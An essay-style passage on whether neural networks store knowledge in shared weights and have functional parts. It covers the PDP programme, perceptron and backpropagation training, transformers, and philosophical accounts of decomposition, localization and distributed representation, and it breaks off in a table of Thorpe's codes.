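# Distributed representation and whether neural networks are integrated systems

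## Neural networks and the parallel distributed processing programme

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple, interconnected elements. It learns from examples instead of being programmed step by step. Such networks underlie today's language models and image recognisers. Since the 1980s, cognitive scientists and philosophers have argued about whether a trained network stores each item of knowledge in its own place or stores all items using the same resources. The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) made the best-known case for shared storage in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and the research programme around their two volumes is usually called PDP.

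### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is made of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. Each connection from one unit to another has a strength, or weight. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding the products, and applying a fixed function to the sum. The simplest such function is a threshold, which gives 1 if the sum exceeds a certain number and 0 otherwise.

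Designers usually arrange units in layers. The input layer takes its values from outside the network, and the output layer delivers the result. The units in between are called hidden units because they connect only to other units. A layer's activation vector is the list of values its units take for a given input. Activation vectors change with the input, but the weights change only with further training.

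Rumelhart and McClelland's volumes include a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes "exclusive or", so its output should be 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One hidden unit receives the first input, x₁, with weight +1 and the second, x₂, with weight −1. The other hidden unit has these weights reversed. Both feed the output unit with weight +1, and every unit turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.01.

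| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Sums at the hidden units | Hidden activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and −1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 and 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Without the hidden layer, a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ cannot do this. It must stay off for (0, 0), so θ cannot be negative. It must turn on for (1, 0) and for (0, 1), so each weight must exceed θ. But then the sum of the weights exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also turns on for (1, 1), where it should stay off. The threshold matters as much as the hidden layer. If every unit merely passed on its weighted sum, two successive tables of weights could be multiplied into one, and the extra layer would add nothing.

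### Training by error correction

In practice, weights are set by training rather than by hand. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt devised a way to train perceptrons, his name for networks without hidden units. Plunkett's survey article *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1988), which shares its title with the two volumes, gives the rule in its simplest form. The error is the target output minus the actual output. Each incoming weight changes by the error times the activation on that connection, and the threshold changes by the same error in the opposite direction.

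Suppose a unit has to learn ordinary "or", starting with both weights at 0 and a threshold of 1, and suppose it turns on when its sum reaches the threshold. The input (0, 1) gives a sum of 0, so the unit stays off when it should be on. The correction raises w₂ to 1 and lowers the threshold to 0. Now (0, 0) wrongly turns the unit on, and the threshold goes back to 1. The input (1, 0) then fails as (0, 1) did, which raises w₁ to 1 and lowers the threshold again, and another showing of (0, 0) restores it. With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 1, all four inputs come out right. (Raise the threshold to 2 and the same weights compute "and".)

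Rosenblatt proved that his procedure finds suitable weights whenever they exist. No such weights exist for the exclusive-or function without hidden units, as shown above, and the procedure cannot train hidden units because it has no target values for them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an analysis of such limits in 1969. Plunkett recounts that many people took it as a verdict on neural networks in general, and that most of the funding disappeared.

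Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in the first PDP volume, overcame the obstacle. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth function, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the error at the output. The procedure works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how the error depends on each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many such shifts, the hidden units respond to something useful, but no one has decided in advance what that is, so researchers have to find out after training.

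### Directions, dot products and the transformer

An activation vector with n entries marks a point in a space of n dimensions, one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is also a list of n numbers. The dot product of an activation vector a with a direction d is

a · d = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

and when d has length one it measures how far a reaches along d. A unit's weighted sum is exactly such a dot product, between its incoming weights and the activation vector of the layer below. Every unit therefore reads off one direction.

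In the exclusive-or network, the output unit's weights, (1, 1), define a direction in the space of hidden-layer activity. The hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 along this direction and (0, 0) scores 0, so the score indicates whether the inputs differ. A second output unit with weights (1, −1) would score the same three vectors 1, −1 and 0, indicating which input was on alone. Both scores depend on both hidden units, but activity along one direction does not affect the score along the other because the directions are perpendicular, with a dot product of zero. At other angles, it would. Researchers now commonly use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and take a feature to be a direction of this sort, whether or not it lines up with the axis of any single unit.

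Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, often of several thousand numbers. Each position in the text has a running total, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between positions. They use dot products to score how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then add in a blend of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Each is a network with a hidden layer, like the exclusive-or network but with thousands of hidden units. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a direction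 for that token. Backpropagation trains the whole network on its prediction errors. The PDP group worked with far smaller and simpler designs, but a transformer also retains what it has learned only in its weights, so one can ask directly whether the group's claims about storage hold for it.

### What the PDP group set out to do

Neural networks were an old idea by the 1980s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that threshold units could carry out logical operations. The PDP project began in December 1981, when Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton decided to write a book on what network models implied for the study of the mind. They expected it to take about six months, but it took four years. The book has 26 chapters in two volumes, written by members of a research group based at the University of California, San Diego, including Francis Crick, Terrence Sejnowski and Paul Smolensky.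 The first volume lays the foundations, and the second applies them to psychology and the brain. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002) report in *Connectionism and the Mind* that the first printing sold out before publication and that 30,000 copies sold within a year.

The group argued against the view that thinking consists of manipulating stored symbols according to rules, as a conventional computer program does. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, give the English past tense as a typical case. A symbolic model retrieves the sounds of a verb, attaches the regular ending and adjusts it to fit the verb's sounds. This handles any regular verb, including invented ones, but it needs a separate memory for exceptions, and the exceptions are not cleanly separate from regular verbs. "Kept" and "said", for example, have the regular ending and are irregular only in their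 vowel.

Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network on the root and past-tense forms of English verbs. It learned to produce regular endings for verbs it had not been trained on. Partway through training, it also began to make mistakes such as "camed" on irregular verbs it had earlier got right, as young children do. The model showed that a system's behaviour can follow a rule to a fair degree without any statement of the rule inside the system. Linguists and philosophers criticised the model fiercely, but this result does not depend on whether it is a good account of how children learn.

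The group had other complaints about symbolic models. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton question the proposal that people understand everyday events through stored scripts, such as one for restaurants and one for birthday parties. People can also imagine a birthday party in a restaurant, for which they presumably have no script, and models that stored knowledge in script-sized packets had great trouble making the packets interact. The group also argued from speed. Neurons work in milliseconds, so a mental act that takes a second has room for only about a hundred steps in sequence, and many operations must happen in parallel at each step.

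Distributed and symbolic approaches were less opposed than the polemics of the time suggest. In their chapter on distributed representations, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart present these as one way of implementing semantic networks or rule systems, not as an alternative to them. They say that this kind of implementation has useful properties, such as automatic generalisation, that the more abstract descriptions do not easily capture.

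### Knowledge in the connections

PDP was one branch of a wider movement, connectionism, and many connectionist models gave each concept its own unit. One such model, in the opening chapter of the PDP volumes, represents memory for the members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has one unit for each man, connected to units for his age, education, occupation and other properties. Activating only the "Jet" unit leads the network to activate the properties typical of a Jet, who is single, in his twenties and has a junior high school education, although no actual member has all three. McClelland (2010), in *Emergence in Cognitive Science*, looks back on such models as stepping stones towards networks in which no part holds a familiar item separately.

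Even in the gang model, a man's unit contains no record of him. The network retrieves his properties only through the weights from his unit to theirs. Both kinds of model therefore store lasting knowledge in their connections. The network keeps no copies of past activation vectors, so remembering means producing a pattern again. PDP researchers went further and held that the weights that store one item also store many others, with no unit or connection reserved for any of them.

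Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate this with a network that links the sight of an object to its smell. Four visual units feed four smell units, and each smell unit simply takes on its weighted sum. The sight of a rose is the vector (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the sight of a steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1). For either object alone one can write down a table of sixteen weights, each +0.25 or −0.25, that turns the sight into the right smell. Add the two tables entry by entry, and the resulting network handles both objects. Its second smell unit, for example, ends up with the weights (−0.5, +0.5, 0, 0). The rose gives this unit (+1)(−0.5) + (−1)(+0.5) = −1, and the steak gives it (−1)(−0.5) + (+1)(+0.5) = +1, which are the values the two smells require. The same pair of weights does the work in both cases, and neither weight belongs to the rose or to the steak. (The sum works this neatly because the two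 sights have a dot product of zero.)

The claim applies only within individual modules of the mind, a limit that its critics and admirers sometimes forget. The group expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They wrote that their representations were "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

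### Whether such a network has working parts

Scientists often explain a complicated system by taking it apart and finding out what each part does, and philosophers of science classify systems by how well this method works on them. The method seems poorly suited to PDP storage. If the same weights store many items, removing a weight or a unit will not remove one item without affecting the others, and perhaps no part smaller than a whole module has an identifiable function.

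The rose-and-steak network gives some reason to doubt that last step. If we subtract the steak's table from the combined weights, the network loses the smell of steak and keeps the smell of the rose. The network can therefore be separated into two tables that overlap at every connection. But we know how to separate them only because we know which tables were added together. Someone who had only the combined weights could split them into two tables in infinitely many ways, and would need a reason to think that one of these splits reflects how the network works.

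Since 2022 researchers have faced that problem in trained networks of realistic size. They have developed methods that break activation vectors into sums of a few directions, and others that break the weights into components, hoping that people can interpret the pieces. If the pieces are real working parts, then a system can spread knowledge over shared weights and still be divisible. The PDP group's account of storage could then be correct without implying that the network is indivisible. But a decomposition can also be a convenient summary of what a network does that doesn't correspond to how the network does it. The main question about distributed networks now is what evidence would distinguish these two possibilities, and which one the existing results support.

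## Localized systems, integrated systems and systems without functional parts

Philosophers call an explanation mechanistic if it describes what the parts of a system do and how they work together. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Richardson studied how scientists arrive at such explanations. Philosophers still use the book's vocabulary when they argue about whether brains and neural networks have functional parts.

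### Assigning tasks to components

Decomposition, in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, means dividing an activity of the whole system into a few subordinate functions that interact little. Localization means identifying each of these functions with the behaviour of a specific component. Localizing a function therefore means claiming that something in the system actually performs it, not just that it would be sensible to perform. Justus Liebig's theory of nutrition (1842) illustrates this difference. Liebig worked out a full set of chemical transformations from food to waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted his data, but Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build substances up.

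Simple localization attributes a whole activity to one component. In 1861, for example, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Complex localization divides the activity into subtasks that different components perform in sequence, as in Carl Wernicke's 1874 work, which assigned different language tasks to different brain areas. Researchers often then discover feedback between the components, and Bechtel and Richardson call such a system integrated. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) cites Terrence Deacon's more recent account of language, in which brain areas that affect the same activity form recurrent loops.

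The exclusive-or network is a case of complex localization because each hidden unit detects one input occurring without the other, and the output unit combines their results. A neural network can therefore be divided into parts with distinct functions, so any argument that networks cannot be divided this way has to rest on something more specific than the fact that they are neural networks, such as superposed storage.

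Systems with separable parts are easier to describe, so scientists have a practical reason to hope for them. Bechtel and Richardson borrow an example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. If ten genes with two variants each are inherited independently, ten frequencies describe a population, one for each gene. If the genes are linked, the description needs the frequency of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of variants, which takes 1,023 independent numbers because the frequencies sum to one. Bechtel and Richardson therefore treat decomposition and localization as heuristics that make a problem manageable but may misdescribe the system. They add that scientists often learn more from a failed decomposition than from a successful one, because the failure exposes influences that no one had considered.

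### Near-decomposability and aggregation

Few systems have parts that do not interact at all. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, described a more common case, which he called near-decomposability. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and depends on them only in aggregate over long periods. The philosopher William Wimsatt suggested measuring this by comparing the strength of interactions within parts with the strength of interactions between them. This measure also gives an estimate of the error a scientist would make by ignoring the interactions between parts.

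The measure depends on where one draws the boundaries. Suppose a system has four units, A, B, C and D. A and B influence each other with strength 1, as do C and D, and all other pairs interact with strength 0.01. The system is nearly decomposable into the pairs AB and CD. If one divides it into AC and BD instead, the strong interactions run between the parts and the weak ones within them. A system is therefore nearly decomposable only relative to a particular division, and someone who tries the wrong divisions may conclude that it has no parts.

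Simon argued that complex systems in nature will usually be nearly decomposable. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces, and each loses any unfinished assembly when a customer interrupts. Tempus must fit all the pieces before a watch holds together. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and then combines them. With a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, Hora's chance of finishing a given subassembly uninterrupted is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Tempus's chance of finishing a watch is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, think the point applies generally, since modular systems also survive random damage better and are easier to repair.

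Bechtel and Richardson doubt that the argument is sufficient, because parts that came together as independent units can later specialise and adapt to each other. Mitochondria were once free-living organisms, but nobody can now understand how they function without considering the cell around them. The argument is weaker still for a network trained by backpropagation, since nobody assembles it from finished pieces and its layers adapt to one another from the start.

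Wimsatt also described the opposite extreme, an aggregative system, in which organization makes no difference. Its parts are interchangeable, and rearranging them has no effect. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of a property but not its kind, and the parts neither help nor hinder each other. The concentration of a fluid is nearly aggregative. Organization can matter even in a very simple system. Povich and Craver point out that two toothpicks stacked the right way can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone.

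The rose-and-steak network satisfies the condition on interactions if one takes its two weight tables as the parts, because their responses add up. With a threshold after the sum, it would no longer satisfy the condition, because a contribution too small to turn a unit on by itself might do so when added to another. Trained networks of interest have such nonlinear steps in every layer, so they are not aggregative overall, though the sums inside them are.

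### Two readings of "integrated"

Bechtel and Richardson define integrated systems as those in which the organization of the whole helps determine what each constituent does. They call these systems "minimally decomposable". In the extreme cases they discuss, the constituents have no function that can be isolated. Bechtel seems more optimistic in his later paper, where the components of an integrated system keep "first-order independence", meaning that one can still say what activity each carries out, although other components modulate it.

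Bechtel's example is a map of the macaque visual system by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen. It has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of all those possible, and most of the connected regions send signals in both directions. Recordings from single cells indicate that the regions still specialise despite these dense connections, with some processing colour, others shape and others movement.

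*Discovering Complexity* treats connectionist networks separately, covering integrated mechanisms in its seventh chapter and interconnected networks in its ninth, which is about "emergent" phenomena. According to the book's detailed contents list, the ninth chapter begins with a section called "Dispensing with Modules". This arrangement suggests a further step, from modules that affect each other to a system with no modules. The chapter belongs to a part of the book called "Emergent Mechanism", so the arrangement does not suggest that networks cannot be explained. Povich and Craver describe a structure that would fit, a regular network of simple nodes with nothing nearly decomposable between the individual nodes and the behaviour of the whole. They still count such a network as a mechanism because its nodes interact in an organized way.

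The statement that neural networks are integrated systems can mean two things. The weak thesis is that a network has parts with identifiable tasks, and that these parts depend on one another. The strong thesis is that no component smaller than the whole network (or a whole module of it) performs an identifiable subtask. Evidence of interaction between parts supports the weak thesis but neither supports nor undermines the strong one.

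The difference is easy to miss because Bechtel and Richardson's account of a decomposable system combines causal and functional requirements. Each component must depend on the others only for its inputs, affect them only through its outputs, and have a specific function that makes sense in isolation. In a network without feedback, every unit trivially meets the causal requirements. The difficulty is saying what each unit's output is for. Every unit computes a weighted sum, so describing a unit that way doesn't explain any division of labour. A network's units can therefore be fully separable causally without having specific functions.

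Some networks do divide their work. Bechtel cites an experiment by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto (1991), who built a system with three separate networks and a fourth that chose which of them would respond to each input. The system had to report either the location or the identity of a letter. Training assigned location to a network without hidden units and identity to one with hidden units, although the designers had not specified this. The experiment shows that training can allocate tasks among modules the designers supply, but it provides little evidence about whether training would create modules inside one undivided network.

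### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that cognition might be better understood through dynamics than through computation, and used the steam engine's governor as an example. A governor keeps the engine's speed steady when its load and steam pressure change. In 1995 van Gelder imagined a governor that runs a program, which measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. He called such a device homuncular because a separate small agent, or homunculus, could do each step.

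James Watt's actual governor has no such steps. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that turns with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the engine speed, the standard equation is

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction at the hinges. The speed appears in the equation for the angle, and the angle, through the valve, affects the speed. Each is continuously changing the other, so no sequence of measuring, calculating and acting exists. Van Gelder concluded that the device is not homuncular.

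Bechtel replies that the governor plainly has parts with different jobs. The valve controls the steam, the arms respond to speed, and the linkage turns the position of the arms into a setting of the valve. Anyone who explains why the governor needs its arms will mention what they contribute to the whole. The equation supports him up to a point. At a steady speed the terms for change are zero, leaving cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so the angle widens as the engine speeds up and carries information about the speed. While the speed is changing, the angle lags behind and this relation fails. Van Gelder emphasized that failure, which bears on whether the angle represents the speed but not on whether the arms have a job, since a part can have a job without representing anything.

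Bechtel has the stronger argument about parts. Equations for continuous mutual influence are compatible with a description of components. Zednik (2011) similarly concluded that two dynamical explanations in cognitive science resemble mechanistic ones. Van Gelder's example does show, as Bechtel readily grants, that the jobs in the real governor do not correspond to the steps of the imagined program. Someone who searched the governor for a component that compares speeds would find none and might wrongly conclude that it had no components.

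The rose-and-steak network illustrates the same danger. Its third and fourth visual units take the values −1 and +1 for both objects, while the first and second units have opposite values for the rose and the steak. Adding the two weight tables makes half of the sixteen weights zero. Any smell unit that should have the same value for both objects ends up connected only to the third and fourth visual units, and any smell unit that should differ ends up connected only to the first and second. The network thus splits into pieces that do not interact at all, one for what the objects share and one for what distinguishes them. An obvious task analysis would have looked for a rose part and a steak part. (The split is fragile. Teach the network a third object whose sight is +1 on all four units, and none of the sixteen weights is zero any more.)

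The governor shows that a system can have parts even when those parts influence one another. But its parts are easy to identify because Watt built it from pieces of metal, so it does not help in finding the parts of a system that nobody built piece by piece.

### Explanations that do without localization

In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) assume that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. Philosophers must then either broaden the idea of a mechanism to include these explanations or admit that some good explanations in biology are not mechanistic.

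Silberstein and Chemero have in mind explanations that appeal to the pattern of connections in a whole network and to how activity in it changes over time. The spread of disease is a simple example from outside the brain. In a "small-world" network, neighbours of the same node tend to be neighbours of each other, yet only a few steps separate any two nodes. Researchers use these two facts to explain how quickly an infection travels, without describing what any particular node does. Silberstein and Chemero think that cognitive capacities, and disorders such as schizophrenia, need explanations of this sort because interactions in the brain reach over long distances and depend on timing and context.

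The mechanist's best reply is that the premise makes decomposition too demanding. In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston distinguishes two versions of decomposition. Atomism specifies what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then explains the whole from these fixed functions. Burnston agrees that complex systems refute atomism. Contextualism lets a part's function change with circumstances. It requires only that we can say what the part is doing within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their functions vary across contexts.

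Burnston's main illustration is a visual area called MT, which neuroscientists long described as the area for motion. In fact, 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth, so one cannot divide MT into a motion part and a depth part. The two responses are statistically independent, and the map of preferred depths across the area cuts across the map of preferred motions. Electrically stimulating MT nevertheless changes an animal's judgements of depth in predictable ways. The case resembles a distributed representation in that each cell helps represent more than one feature. MT as a whole still has a profile of functions that distinguishes it from other areas.

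This shows that a system's complexity does not imply that it lacks functional parts. It does not show that every complex system has them, and Burnston does not claim that it does. Contextualism also needs a limit on what counts as a context. If every new input were its own context, one could give any unit in any network a "function" for each input simply by recording its activation, and the strong thesis would be false by definition. Burnston sets the limit by requiring useful generalization, which means that a description of what a part does in one context should predict what it will do for untested inputs. The strong thesis, if true, would not rule out explanation. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that cognitive models can meet the standards for good explanation without describing a mechanism.

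### Parts that do not occupy a place

Area MT is a patch of tissue, but the components proposed for artificial networks are often more abstract. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that individual neurons, weights and attention heads often have no clear role, and that researchers look for other components. The leading candidates are directions in the space of activation vectors and, more recently, vectors in the space of all weights. This raises the question of whether such directions and vectors can be parts of a network.

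Bechtel and Richardson explicitly allow a functional unit to be scattered through a system. Povich and Craver require a component to lie within the whole that it helps compose, as a direction's units and a weight vector's connections do within a network. But a scattered component usually has some part of the system to itself, whereas two directions can involve exactly the same units, and two weight vectors can involve exactly the same connections. These claims leave open whether parts may overlap completely.

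If a part is something that an experimenter can alter while leaving other parts alone, perpendicular directions in activation space qualify as well as neurons do. Suppose an experimenter adds c times d to an activation vector a, where d is a direction of length one. The score along d rises by c, since (a + cd) · d = a · d + c. The score along any other direction e changes by c(d · e), which is zero if d and e are perpendicular. The scores along all directions perpendicular to d therefore stay the same, even though the activation of every unit may have changed.

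A plane contains infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions, and they all qualify, so the choice among them has to be based on the network's own operations. In the exclusive-or network, the thresholds act on each hidden unit separately, which singles out the two axes, and the output unit reads off the direction (1, 1), which singles out that direction too. No operation in the network depends on the direction (2, 1) in particular. A researcher could still measure activity along it, and even find that it correlates with some property of the input, but this would not show that the network uses it.

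Even a direction that later layers use may not count as a part. In Watt's governor, the arms are a component, and their angle is a quantity that varies from moment to moment. Activity along a direction is like the angle. The weights that produce or respond to this activity are the closest counterpart to the arms, because they persist from one input to the next and carry out the transformations. That is one reason to look for mechanisms among vectors of weights. Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between a vehicle, the internal item that carries information, and its content, the property that the item stands for. Finding that a direction carries the content "French text" identifies a vehicle but not the components that use it.

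Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition. They point out that mechanisms in biology contain smaller mechanisms, and that the useful level depends on what a researcher wants to predict or control. This argument is persuasive about levels of detail. One researcher may treat "punctuation" as a single component while another separates commas from full stops, and both can be right. It is less persuasive when two decompositions at the same level of detail predict different results for the same intervention, because at most one prediction can be right, whatever the researcher's purpose.

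### What evidence would place a network

Researchers can apply these categories once they know which experimental results would identify each one. The components in the table can be units, groups of units, directions with the weights that use them, or vectors of weights.

| Category | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregative system | The components' separate contributions add up to the network's behaviour in any arrangement | The effect of one component depends on which others are active |
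| Simple localization | One component accounts for the whole task, and the rest are dispensable for it | Other components supply necessary steps |
| Complex localization, with near-decomposability | Each component has a subtask, and its behaviour is predictable from its own inputs with little error | The predictions fail unless they take in much of the rest of the network |
| Integrated system | Each component has a subtask that holds for new inputs within a known context, but other components alter how it performs it | No description of a component's task carries over to new inputs |
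| System without functional parts | Every serious candidate for a decomposition fails to yield components with stable tasks | A single decomposition succeeds |

Removing components is not enough to produce this evidence. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's warning that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, even though the resistor is not a hum suppressor. Researchers also need to explain what the component contributes when the whole system is working, and to test that explanation by other means, such as stimulating the component or transplanting its activity.

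Feedback is also an unreliable sign of integration in artificial networks. While a transformer computes its scores for the next token, its later layers do not send signals back to earlier ones, so it lacks the loops that made Bechtel's examples integrated. Its parts can still depend on one another in the way that matters for the weak thesis, and a component with a clear effect in one sentence may do something else in another.

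The strong thesis is by far the hardest to establish, because it denies that any suitable parts exist. Showing that individual units have no tasks is not enough if directions or weight vectors might have them, just as dividing the four-unit system into AC and BD could not show that it lacked parts. The best support would come from a wide and fair search that found many decompositions that reproduced the network's behaviour equally well and equally simply but identified different tasks, with none predicting the results of new interventions better than an arbitrary division of the network would.

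## What it means for a representation to be distributed

People who argue that a neural network lacks functional parts usually start from the claim that its representations are distributed. Connectionists have used "distributed" in several senses, and only some of these give a reason to expect that a network will be hard to divide into parts.

### Patterns over shared units

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation distributed when a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities. They contrast this with a local representation, in which each entity has its own unit.

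In one of their examples, the pattern for a chimpanzee has a part that it shares with the patterns for all other apes and a part that distinguishes chimpanzees. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights on connections from all the active units change, so the network also starts to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the change for the shared units but leave it for the units that distinguish chimpanzees. A model with one unit per species would need some additional process to generalise like this.

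Hinton and colleagues also analyse coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs and the ranges overlap. Suppose 100 units must encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local code divides the square into a ten-by-ten grid and assigns one unit to each cell. A dot moving straight across the square passes through ten cells, so the code distinguishes ten positions along its path.

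If each unit has a circular zone of radius 0.1 centred at a random point, the moving dot enters every zone whose centre lies within 0.1 of its path. That strip has an area of 0.2 and contains about 20 centres. The set of active units changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so it changes about 40 times. With a radius of 0.2, it changes about 80 times. The larger zones make each unit a less precise guide to the dot's location, but the combination of active units locates the dot more precisely.

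In a space of k dimensions, the accuracy of such a code is proportional to n rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of their zones. Doubling the radius therefore improves accuracy 32-fold in six dimensions but has no effect in one. The grid's accuracy grows only with the kth root of n.

The code is this accurate only when dots are far enough apart. Dots that lie close together fall in the same zones, so the code does not distinguish them. As a rough rule, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the spacing between dots that are present together. Nearby dots also activate nearly the same units and so have nearly the same effects on the next layer, which is useful only if nearby dots call for similar responses.

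### Van Gelder's criterion

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts van Gelder's 1991 search for a property that all distributed representations share and other representations lack. The weakest candidate is being extended, which means using many units to represent each item. Too many things meet this condition. Psychologists who believe in mental images think they extend over large areas of the brain, but connectionists don't mean mental images when they talk about distributed representations. A number stored in 32 bits on a computer is also extended, although each of those bits belongs to that number alone.

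Coarse coding is more demanding because the units' ranges must overlap. Van Gelder thought an adequate definition had to be stronger still, and proposed superposition. Two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources can be units that carry several patterns or weights that hold several associations. Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since two items may share only some of their resources. He also accepted that any measure of it depends on what counts as a resource.

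"The same resources" could still describe a pocket calculator, whose display uses the same few segments to show different digits at different times. It could also describe a layer of units that carries one pattern after another. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), excludes such cases with a stricter formulation, which requires a single state to represent many contents simultaneously. Weights that hold many associations meet this condition, but an activation vector meets it only when it represents several things at once.

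Van Gelder also argued there that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones, whereas Hinton and colleagues regarded distributed patterns as one way to implement symbolic schemes.

### Equipotentiality and kinds of content

In a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder lists equipotentiality as a separate notion. A representation is equipotential if any sufficiently large part of it can stand for the whole item. The usual example is a hologram, because a fragment of one still shows the entire scene, though less sharply. Equipotentiality does not require superposition, since ten copies of one photograph have it. Superposition also does not guarantee equipotentiality. If four on-off units represent sixteen items, with one pattern for each, losing any unit makes each item indistinguishable from one other.

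The same entry concedes that the search for a definition in terms of how items correspond to resources "may be misguided", and mentions John Haugeland's alternative. In *Representational Genera*, Haugeland asks what separates broad kinds of representation, such as the logical kind (languages, calculi, computer programs) and the iconic kind (pictures, maps, scale models). He held that the kinds differ in their contents, whereas on the usual view a sentence and a picture can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it.

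In *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, Roth quotes Haugeland's example comparing a sentence with a silhouette. The sentence "the Earth is round" identifies an object and one of its properties, whereas a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background presents only a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence would still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

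Haugeland also asked whether distributed representation is a further kind of representation. His criterion requires showing that networks represent something that neither sentences nor pictures do, so counting how many items share a unit cannot settle the question. A reader of Roth's essay replied that the argument depends on what "content" means, since a picture and a sentence can be about the same object. By "content", Haugeland meant the object as the representation presents it. Either way, the criterion has little bearing on functional parts, because a network might represent a special kind of content and still have a separate component for each piece of it.

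### Clark's reply to Marinov

LibreTexts objects that none of van Gelder's candidates separates connectionist models from classical, symbolic ones. Overlapping circles in a Venn diagram are a coarse code, because each circle locates an item roughly and their intersection locates it precisely. Some classical theories of reasoning use such diagrams or something similar. Even superposition seems to occur in classical models that define concepts by lists of features, since the feature "has wings" helps represent both canaries and robins.

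The philosopher Andy Clark had already answered a similar objection from Marinov in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993). He conceded that classical models can break concepts into small features and learn from statistics. The program ID3, for instance, uses examples to build a decision tree, which sorts cases by testing their features in sequence. Clark argued that networks differ in how they store what they have learned. This difference may not show in a system's answers to the current problem, but it shows during learning and when the system later trains on something new. A program that stores each task in a separate decision tree can add a tree without changing the others, but training a network on a second task changes weights that it needs for the first.

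Clark's reply is persuasive because it points to a difference that experimenters can look for, but it also needs an account of what the network represents. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complained that Clark never supplied one. A hidden layer's activation vectors change gradually during training, and Clark did not say when they begin to represent anything. The complaint applies equally to van Gelder's definition, since nobody can count the contents that share a resource without first deciding what those contents are.

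Superposed storage is not unique to neural networks. Programmers have used Bloom filters since 1970 to record which items belong to a set. Each item switches on several bits in one shared row, and a program tests for an item by checking whether all its bits are on. Different items may share bits, so switching off one item's bits can delete others. This example counts against defining connectionism by superposition, but it does not affect whether networks have parts.

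The feature lists are a weaker counterexample than Bloom filters. Both use the same parts to represent many items, but a feature list is easy to separate into parts that are meaningful on their own. "Has wings" means the same thing for the canary as for the robin, whereas a bit in a Bloom filter doesn't stand for any property shared by the items that set it.

### Thorpe's four codes

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes much the same distinction with examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who described four ways on-off units could represent coloured shapes. The table applies these codes to four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects. For each code, the last column shows how many of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of objects a single threshold unit in the next layer could respond to, a measure of how useful the code is to that layer.

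| Thorpe's name | Units | Units active for a green square | Sets one threshold unit can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One reserved for green squares | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | One for green and one for square | 6,902 |
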